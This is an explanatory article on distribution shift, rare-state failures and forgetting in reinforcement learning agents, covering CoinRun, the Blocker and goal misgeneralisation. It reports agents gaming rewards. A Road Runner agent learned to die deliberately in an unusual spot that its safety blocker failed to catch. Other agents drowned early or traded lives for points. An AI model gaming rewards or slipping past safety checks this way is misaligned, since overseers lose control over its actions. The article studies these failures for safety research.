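# Distribution shift and rare-state failures in reinforcement learning agents: why tail events matter for safety

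## How a trained agent comes to have states it handles badly

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a road, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. An agent can reach a high average score and still behave very badly in situations that rarely or never came up in training. Those situations may matter more than the average score when a single failure can do great harm.

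*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *state* is everything about the agent's situation at one moment that affects what happens next. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one drive, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects during it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by how likely each one is.

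### Why the agent learns so little from rare states

That average is taken over the states the policy itself visits. The *state distribution* is how often each state comes up when a given policy acts in a given environment. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the training objective as a weighted average of the values of all states. A state's value is the return the agent can expect from there onwards, and its weight is the probability that the policy visits it.

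The same weight reappears in the learning rule. A large family of algorithms improves a policy by nudging the network's parameters, written θ, in whatever direction raises the average return J. A result called the policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ q(s, a) ∇π(a | s, θ)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇π is the change to the parameters that would make the action more likely. The factor q(s, a) is the expected return after taking the action. The inner sum pushes the policy, state by state, towards actions with high returns. The factor μ(s), the probability of visiting state s under the current policy, multiplies this push. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likewise writes the theorem as an average over visited states. If μ(s) is one in a million, the push from that state shrinks by a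 factor of a million, and if it is zero, the state contributes nothing, however disastrous the policy's action there would be.

In the formula, severity can make up for rarity, because q(s, a) can be enormous in a state where a wrong action loses a million points. But no practical algorithm computes the formula's sum over all states. REINFORCE, the simplest of the family, runs the policy for an episode and updates it only from the states that came up. A rare state therefore adds nothing to most updates, and when it does come up, it adds a single noisy sample. Santana points out that returns vary so much between episodes that even ordinary learning may need a great many episodes. A situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes turns up about ten times in a training run of a million, and the agent has only those encounters in which to try different actions and find out which of them works.

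A trained policy produces an action even in states it never visited during training. The same network computes actions for all states, so its output in an unvisited state depends on what it learned in other states. This generalization often works well, and agents could not handle anything larger than a toy problem without it. However, the training objective does not measure how good the policy's actions are in unvisited states.

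### Four kinds of unfamiliar state

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of states in training and the distribution in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that some researchers define it by comparing whole sequences of states and actions, others by comparing the frequency of state-action pairs, and others by comparing the data from training and deployment. Distinguishing four situations clears up part of the confusion.

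A *rare state* belongs to the training distribution but comes up so seldom that the agent learns little about it. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a million purchased tickets, which will probably not include a grand prize, the outcome people care about most. Koopman is writing about driverless cars, which are not pure reinforcement learning agents, but the point holds for any system that learns from a sample. An example for a car is a dry road made slippery by spilled oil or sand. More data of the same sort would eventually contain such a case.

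An *out-of-distribution* state is one that training never or practically never produces. Suppose a company has driving data from only dry days and rainy days. A frozen road lies far outside that data. A damp road lies between the two clusters, but Koopman notes that the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. More data from the same kinds of days will not help, so the company needs a new source. The company cannot tell a rare state from an out-of-distribution state by looking at its data, because both are missing from it. Koopman defines an *edge case* broadly enough to include both, as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Heavy parkas are an edge case for a system trained only on data gathered in summer.

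Sometimes the world changes between training and use. Wibowo and colleagues sort these changes by which part of the agent's interaction with the world differs, such as the starting states, the observations, the effects of actions or the rewards. Kirk and colleagues give driving examples of the first three: a new city changes where episodes start, night or fog changes what the cameras record, and a different road surface changes how the car brakes. A changed world can bring entirely new states or make formerly rare states common. It can also change the right action while the scene still looks familiar, as when there is invisible ice on the road. When Wibowo and colleagues altered one component at a time in a small grid world, the ranking of three standard algorithms depended on which component was altered, so evidence that an agent copes with fog is weak evidence that it copes with ice.

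An agent's own behaviour can also take it into unfamiliar states, even when the environment does not change. A driving agent that learns to go faster reaches bends at speeds it has never experienced. Many algorithms estimate from past data what each action is worth, then change the policy to suit those estimates. The new policy then leads the agent to states that the past data hardly covered, where the estimates are little better than guesses. The problem is acute when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. Wibowo and colleagues do not count an ordinary policy update as a change in the environment. This distinction helps to diagnose a failure, but the agent is equally unprepared in both cases. As a policy improves, the agent also stops visiting the states it has learned to avoid, so it no longer gets fresh experience of them.

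### The subject enters AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed distributional shift among five practical research problems about accidents. In its running example, a cleaning robot uses harsh factory-floor methods in an office, or tries to wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered a pet before. The paper proposed that a system trained on one distribution and deployed on another should often perform well on the second, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Detection matters because a system outside its training distribution may perform poorly and wrongly rate its performance as good.

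A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) tested for this problem in a set of miniature worlds, none larger than ten cells by ten. In one of them the agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal, and after training the experimenters move the bridge by one cell. The reward in this world measures exactly what the designers want, so a failure here has a different source from the better-known cases in which designers reward the wrong thing. Two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, did not solve the suite satisfactorily.

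Agents built on language models have since done better on that toy shift task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), they scored strongly negative on it before reinforcement learning but did well afterwards, in both training and validation. In another world from the same suite, the smaller models learned to head for the water, because drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering in search of the goal. More generally, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) matches specific causes of shift to specific safety problems, so that methods for one can be used on the other.

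### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of what an agent loses in new surroundings is the *generalisation gap*. Kirk and colleagues define it for a policy π as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training environments) − R(π, test environments)

where R is the expected return, averaged over the environments in the set. In Procgen, a collection of games whose levels a program generates, researchers commonly train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels. The game CoinRun made such gaps well known. Test levels may come from the same generator as the training levels, or from a different one, and the second is the harder and more realistic examination. For years much of the field set no examination of either kind. Standard benchmarks such as the Atari games tested an agent on the very environment it had trained on, where the gap is zero by construction.

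An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that acts at random, for example, will probably have a gap of zero because it does equally badly everywhere, so Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap to supplement test performance, not replace it. The gap is also limited as a measure of safety because both terms in the formula are averages.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per episode but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure that loses 1,000 points. The expected loss from failure is 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 per episode, so the mean return falls from 1 to 0.99. People tend to attribute a 1% drop to noise. A second agent that earns 1.02 points and fails three times as often has the same mean, so average return gives no basis for choosing between them.

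A test of 10,000 episodes has a (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%, chance of showing no failures by the first agent. If the agent runs for a million episodes after deployment, it will fail about ten times.

The generalisation gap is also a poor measure of rare catastrophic failures. Suppose the same agent fails once in 10,000 episodes in new environments instead of once in 100,000. Catastrophic failures are then ten times as frequent, but mean return falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, a gap of 0.09.

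Averages can also hide changes over time. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents with the same average return of 10 in an environment that keeps drifting further from the one they trained in. One performs consistently throughout, while another starts as the best of the three and ends as the worst.

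A test without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this *rule of three*, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The clean test of 10,000 episodes thus rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the agent's true rate. At 3 in 10,000, the mean return would be 0.70 instead of 0.99. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 episodes without a failure, and an agent whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 has only a one in twenty chance of completing them all without failing.

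Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes of ordinary random testing. A car maker that considers one accident worse than 100 million faultless miles would therefore need at least 100 million miles of test driving. Even this figure assumes that the test draws its situations from the same distribution as real use. The rule of three accounts for rare states, but not for states that the test could not produce or for changes in the world after testing.

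### Two meanings of a heavy tail

A *tail event* is a low-probability event, here one harmful enough to matter despite its rarity. Calling a distribution "heavy-tailed" can mean two things, which require different remedies.

They may mean that a few events are severe enough to account for a large share of all the harm. Koopman calls a severe car crash an inverse lottery win, very rare per mile but very harmful when it happens. If the agent in the worked example failed once in 100 million episodes and lost a million points each time, the expected loss would still be 0.01 points per episode. But there would now be a 99% chance that the operator's records showed no failures after a million episodes of use.

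They may also mean, as Koopman does, a huge number of different kinds of event, each very unlikely, that together happen fairly often. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) introduced LavaGrid, a test world that isolates this idea. About 94% of the time, LavaGrid contains no lava. The rest of the time, the lava takes one of about 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements. Each arrangement represents a different class of event, just as a dog running in front of a car is a different kind of hazard from a patch of ice. An agent in LavaGrid therefore meets danger fairly often, but almost never the same danger twice.

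Fixing one cause of failure reduces risk less when failures have many different causes. If an agent's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a single cause, engineers can find and fix it after the first failure, and the risk is gone. If the same rate is instead the sum of 10,000 causes, each with a probability of one in a billion, the ten failures expected in the first million episodes will almost certainly have ten different causes, and fixing all ten lowers the failure rate by only a tenth of one percent. Real cases fall between these extremes, because a repair for one kind of event often helps with similar ones. LavaGrid deliberately prevents this by hiding the lava from the agent, so it shows the variety problem at its worst. Only experiments and field records can establish how far repairs carry over in practice.

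## Game agents that forget the disasters they have learned to avoid

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops collecting new examples of it. In the mid-2010s, researchers found that agents playing simple games kept returning to such disasters throughout training.

### How avoiding a disaster leads back to it

The best-known game agent of the time was the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its neural network estimates the expected return, Q(s, a), of each action a in a state s, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

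y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The training examples come from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent steps in which new steps overwrite the oldest.

Early in training the agent often runs into disasters, so its estimates for the actions that cause them fall and it begins to choose other actions. New steps then contain no disasters, and after a while the buffer contains none either. But because all states share one network, updates meant for ordinary states also shift the estimates for dangerous ones. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls such side effects *churn*. Without disasters in the data to correct these shifts, the fatal action may eventually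 have the highest estimate again. The agent then takes it, the disaster reappears in the data, and the cycle repeats.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues named this cycle after Sisyphus, who had to roll the same boulder uphill for ever, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016). They point out that an agent with a separate table entry for every state would not have the problem, because each entry would stay the same until the agent returned to that state. But tables are unworkable for large problems.

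A bigger penalty for the disaster does not break the cycle, because the agent learns from the penalty only while examples of the disaster are still in the buffer. Keeping every experience forever only slows the cycle. Suppose an agent has 1,000 disasters early on and then none. After 100 million steps, those disasters make up one in 100,000 stored examples, and a training batch of 32 includes one about once every 3,000 updates.

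### Two toy problems and a danger classifier

Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the effect in its simplest form. The player stands on a hill that runs from 0 to 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it is highest at the far right, but a player who passes either end falls off and the episode ends. A good policy only needs to go left above some threshold and right below it. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, which they attribute to the shape of the reward. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. Both problems have exact solutions, so their difficulty does not explain the failures.

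The remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are few. The program trains F on batches drawn half from each buffer, so danger states make up half of the training examples however rare catastrophes become. It then subtracts λF(s′) from the DQN's target y, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

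In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole with a short warning distance, some agents survived for millions of steps but others kept failing, because the classifier signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the distance to 20 steps. They also tried replaying catastrophic states to the DQN more often, without a classifier, and found no improvement.

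Results were less uniform on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three and reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but it hardly changed the catastrophe rate in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent had found a way to score more points by losing lives.

Their mathematical guarantee does not rule this out, because it limits only the loss in reward, not the number of catastrophes. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate classifier, and a best policy that enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. An agent that learns the best policy under the added penalty then loses at most λε in average reward, which is 0.005 when λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The classifier also has to learn from catastrophes that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the first one of each kind.

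### Pong and the learning rate

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found the same forgetting in A3C, an algorithm that learns from fresh experience without a replay buffer and uses a network that gives each action a probability. In Pong, the table-tennis video game, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game but makes a clean test. They gave one agent a penalty for this that was larger than anything it could earn by playing well. Its catastrophe rate fell and stayed low, but did not reach zero.

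In an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3. The remaining catastrophes could have happened because A3C picks its actions partly at random or because it was still learning. Saunders and colleagues separated these causes by making the agent always take its most probable action, and by setting the learning rate to zero so that the network stopped changing. In these runs they blocked the catastrophic actions and counted the attempts.

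| How the agent picks actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone raised the failure rate. The rate fell only when learning stopped, which is strong evidence that forgetting was the main cause. But freezing the network prevents further learning and preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment, which could be one with a 0.3 chance of the fatal action. The swings in that probability also make safety tests less reliable while the agent is still training. A test run when the probability is one in a billion will find nothing wrong, but further training may soon make the result worthless.

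### Blocking catastrophic actions, and its price

Saunders and colleagues therefore put the safeguard outside the agent. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, then took over permanently. Even if the agent forgot to avoid a catastrophic action, the Blocker would still intercept it.

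Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With blocking, they caused none in Pong, where the catastrophe was entering a forbidden zone, or in Space Invaders, where it was shooting their own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker worked even on an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the zone. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, blocking cut deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

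An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed when the agent's learning shifted the distribution of states the Blocker had to classify. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. This position looked unlike most others in the game, and the Blocker failed to prevent the deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000-frame training set, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

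The time a person must spend collecting examples for the Blocker is the number of catastrophes it needs to see, times the number of frames the person must watch to find one, times the seconds per frame. In Pong this was 120 × 166 × 0.8 seconds, or a little over four hours. The total was that low because the agent, at the start of training, attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 frames. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about every 100,000. Teaching the Blocker what to stop therefore takes longer when the agent is already competent. If the agent had been that good from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

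Even these figures come from easy cases, since Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a last-moment move could prevent. For Montezuma's Revenge, a large maze game, they estimated that a person would have to watch the agent for at least a year.

### Events that the world seldom produces

A disaster can also be rare regardless of what the agent does, as when a network cable fails or a gust of wind rolls a robot over. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studied this case before the field adopted deep networks. In its model, a rare event happens with a small probability ε at each step and determines the next state. Otherwise, the next state depends on the agent's action.

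Their method learns in a simulator where the event's probability is raised from its real value, ε, to a higher value, ε̂. It corrects for the difference by multiplying each learning target by a weight, which is ε/ε̂ when the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it does not. If ε = 0.001 and ε̂ = 0.5, the event happens in half of all steps but has a weight of 0.002. Its average contribution is therefore 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, the same as in reality, but the agent experiences it 500 times as often. This reweighting is called *importance sampling*, and it can also be used to test finished agents. The method adjusts ε̂ during learning so that rare events' share of the samples roughly matches their share of a state's value.

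Frank and colleagues tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network that linked ten cities with no spare routes, so any broken link cut off traffic and brought heavy penalties. Each link normally failed about once in 1,460 days. The method raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. With ordinary learning, the estimates varied widely and reached the same value only in longer runs.

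To use the method, engineers need a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and they must know which states count as rare events and the true rate ε. If they believe that links fail every eight years when they fail every four, the method will underestimate the expected losses by about half. The method doesn't help with failures that nobody thought to simulate. The model also excludes disasters that the agent's own actions can cause, such as falling off the hill in Adventure Seeker.

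Despite the paper's title, the method only evaluates a fixed policy. The network planner followed a simple hand-written rule throughout. OFFER (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2016) also improves the policy and learns which rare events to sample more often, but it still needs an environment whose conditions it can alter.

### Forgetting in recent agents

DQN and A3C are old algorithms, but forgetting is still a problem. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, measure it by updating a network on data sampled from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the network, so if its predictions change on average, it has lost information. They found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tried, even when the task and the data distribution stayed fixed. In a DQN learning Cart-Pole, forgetting rose and fell with the error in the network's estimates. Some forgetting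 also seems useful, because the networks that trained fastest in their regression experiments were not the ones that forgot least.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a replay buffer affects forgetting. The researchers trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill as soon as the second layout began. SAC, which had a replay buffer of a million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had overwritten half of the examples from the first layout. The experiment tested changes of task rather than avoided disasters, but in both situations the agent loses what its data no longer contain.

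When Nolle and colleagues mixed all four layouts throughout training, the agents did about as well on each layout as agents trained on that layout alone, so the networks had enough capacity to learn all four. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting that penalises changes to parameters important for earlier tasks, helped PPO only a little. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that such remedies tend to work less well in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples.

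Agents can also lose safe habits. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm do a series of household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits, tipped the mug more often when the task changed from a faucet to a button. Violations jumped again when the arm returned to the button task, although the rule about the mug had never changed, so the task's unfamiliarity might explain the first increase but not the second. A variant of elastic weight consolidation with a safety penalty avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of tasks, against 85%, and an arm that completes fewer tasks has fewer chances to tip the mug. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise warns that a robot which keeps its task performance while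 adapting does not necessarily stay safe.

Findings conflict on how much reinforcement learning makes broadly pretrained models forget. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on example answers, in language models and a robot model. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. The paper attributes this to training on the model's own outputs, which favours solutions close to the original model. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons relied on old or narrow benchmarks. It reports that reinforcement learning still caused substantial forgetting on five recent tasks for models that handle both images and text.

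Luo and colleagues trace the problem to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. The penalty is computed on data from the current task, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier tasks, so the penalty protects old skills only if the old and new data are similar. An avoided disaster is an extreme case of this mismatch, because the agent's current data contain no examples of it.

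## CoinRun: agents that master their training levels and fail on new ones

An agent that has forgotten nothing can play its training levels almost perfectly and still die on a new level of the same game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to measure this problem in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The game can generate as many new levels as an experiment needs.

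CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, past chasms, saws and pacing enemies. The episode ends if the character touches an obstacle or if 1,000 steps pass, and only the coin earns a reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so experimenters can train and test agents on separate levels drawn from the same distribution. The test levels contain the same kinds of obstacles in new arrangements. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun.

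### How many levels an agent needs

In the original CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They repeated the experiment five times with new sets. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the better of their two standard networks reached the coin.

| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) |
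|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agent trained on 100 levels failed in 0.6% of episodes on those levels and 33.4% on new ones, about 55 times as often. When the supply of training levels was unlimited, the gap disappeared, but the agent still failed on about 1.7% of new levels.

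Agents need more varied training levels in some other games. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. Across Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues found that closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels per game. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised scores on the training levels too, which seldom happens in supervised learning. The researchers attribute this to skills that agents learn on easy levels and use on hard ones.

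### Why agents memorise

The training objective counts only the return on the training levels, whether the agent earns it through a general skill or by recognising each level. The agent with unlimited levels saw about two million of them. The same number of episodes spread over 100 levels gives an agent about 20,000 attempts at each. Since a level never changes, "jump at this patch of ground" works as well as "jump before a saw", and training does not favour the second rule. The first rule is of little use to an agent that trains on two million different levels.

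In an experiment with Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next level after each success and returning to the first after a failure. This roughly imitates how researchers train agents on Atari games. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

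Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard remedies for memorisation on CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels. The remedies narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and new ones, but none was a substitute for more training levels. They included penalising large network parameters and covering random rectangles of the image. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than either, perhaps because random moves disrupt memorised sequences. Combining several remedies was only slightly better than using one, so they may all address the same cause.

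### Deaths on unseen levels

An agent can fail a level harmlessly or fatally, and its average return may not show which. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) therefore counted catastrophes separately. They began with five-by-five grids, each containing one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for stepping onto lava, and got nothing for running out of time. They accepted timeouts in new grids but treated any step onto lava as a catastrophe.

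Two agents can have the same generalisation gap even if only one of them ever dies. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for dying and 0 for running out of time, and both agents score a perfect 1 in training. The first agent reaches the goal in 90% of new grids and dies in the other 10%, so its mean return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The second reaches the goal in 80% of new grids and wanders harmlessly until time runs out in the rest, so its mean return is also 0.8. Both have a generalisation gap of 0.2. CoinRun's rewards are even less informative because they don't distinguish deaths from timeouts. The original game gives no reward for either, and Kenton and colleagues' version deducts 5 points for both.

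In the grids, a standard DQN still walked into lava on new layouts after training on 1,000 others. Two additions reduced these deaths significantly. One was an *ensemble* of nine DQNs that started from different random parameters, learned separately, and chose actions by their average estimate. In one example, a single network rated the move into the lava highest, but the average did not. The other was a blocking classifier like the one Saunders and colleagues used, except that it learned from the agent's own deaths in simulation instead of a person's decisions. If it classified an action as too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and the episode ended if no action passed. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than the standard DQN, possibly because the classifier rejected too many safe moves.

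For CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Agents that played their training levels perfectly still died on new ones. This time, neither a majority vote among the five agents nor averaging their action preferences reduced deaths significantly. The researchers suspect that the delay between the mistake and the death explains the different result. The character in CoinRun jumps and lands in lava several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air, whereas the fatal action in the grid leads straight into the lava. They did not test a blocker in CoinRun, but one that judges only the final step before the lava would act too late.

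The ensemble did give some warning. Each agent estimates the return it can expect from the current state, and Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five estimates into a danger score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here α and β are fixed weights. A large σ means that the agents disagree, which is more likely in states unlike those they learned from. The agent asks for help when the score crosses a threshold. On 1,000 new levels, including σ improved predictions of a death one step ahead for agents with only 10 training levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. The most accurate warnings thus came when the character was probably already falling. Such late warnings would be more useful in a system where a person can still intervene at the last moment.

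### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

Every CoinRun level has the coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward even across unlimited levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

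Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a script that picked at random among rightward moves and jumps. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at staying alive.

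Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Under their formal definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more probable under a model of agents pursuing some reward than under a model of policies with no goal. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than capability failure, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. In CoinRun the misdirected agent only misses a coin, so the experiment shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen but doesn't test whether it is more dangerous.

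Small changes in the training levels can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in new levels. A maze game needed a larger change, because agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location in the top right corner until the training mazes spread it over quite a large area. In all these cases the researchers knew which coincidence to remove, but designers of a more complex system may not know that their training data contain one.

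Training on average reward makes little use of the informative levels if they are very rare. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000. An agent that always ignores misplaced coins then loses at most 0.01% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on *regret* instead, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. The aim is to minimise the agent's regret in the environments where it is highest, so a level with a misplaced coin counts fully however rare it is. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralisation, and that minimising the worst expected regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted the problem better than training on randomly drawn levels, although they did not always find the policy that minimises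 worst-case regret. The level generator must still be able to produce the informative levels.

It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will adopt. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. But in the mazes of Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents generally followed shape more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find one object, or first one object and then another, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features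 that the second goal lacked. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts such preferences from the training history, but so far it covers only these mazes.

### Asking for help in an unfamiliar state

An agent that cannot handle every new state might still detect one and ask a supervisor for help, much as some driverless cars ask remote operators. A typical design computes an uncertainty score at every step and lets the supervisor choose the next action if the score exceeds a threshold. Designers set the threshold using scores recorded during training, and lowering it makes the agent ask more often.

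In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this design on the moved coin. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. To decide when the agent should get help, they first tried five measures of its uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its most likely action. On 1,000 levels, all five did better than no help, even when the agent rarely used the mentor. But it used the mentor mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

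The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. It barely beat the five action-based measures when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels, and did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. But an agent that asked for help equally often at random moments clearly outperformed all five action-based measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Random requests bring in the mentor early and throughout the level, when it can still guide the agent to the coin.

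To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask, using the moved-coin levels for training. This would be impossible in most real uses because nobody has the new environment in advance. Both programs far outperformed random asking. The one that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

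This suggests that the agent's network did not represent the coin. In training, the agent never needed to know where the coin was, because running right was always enough. An uncertainty score computed from such a network cannot change when the coin is moved. More generally, an agent may be least able to recognise a new situation when the thing that has changed is something it has learned to ignore.

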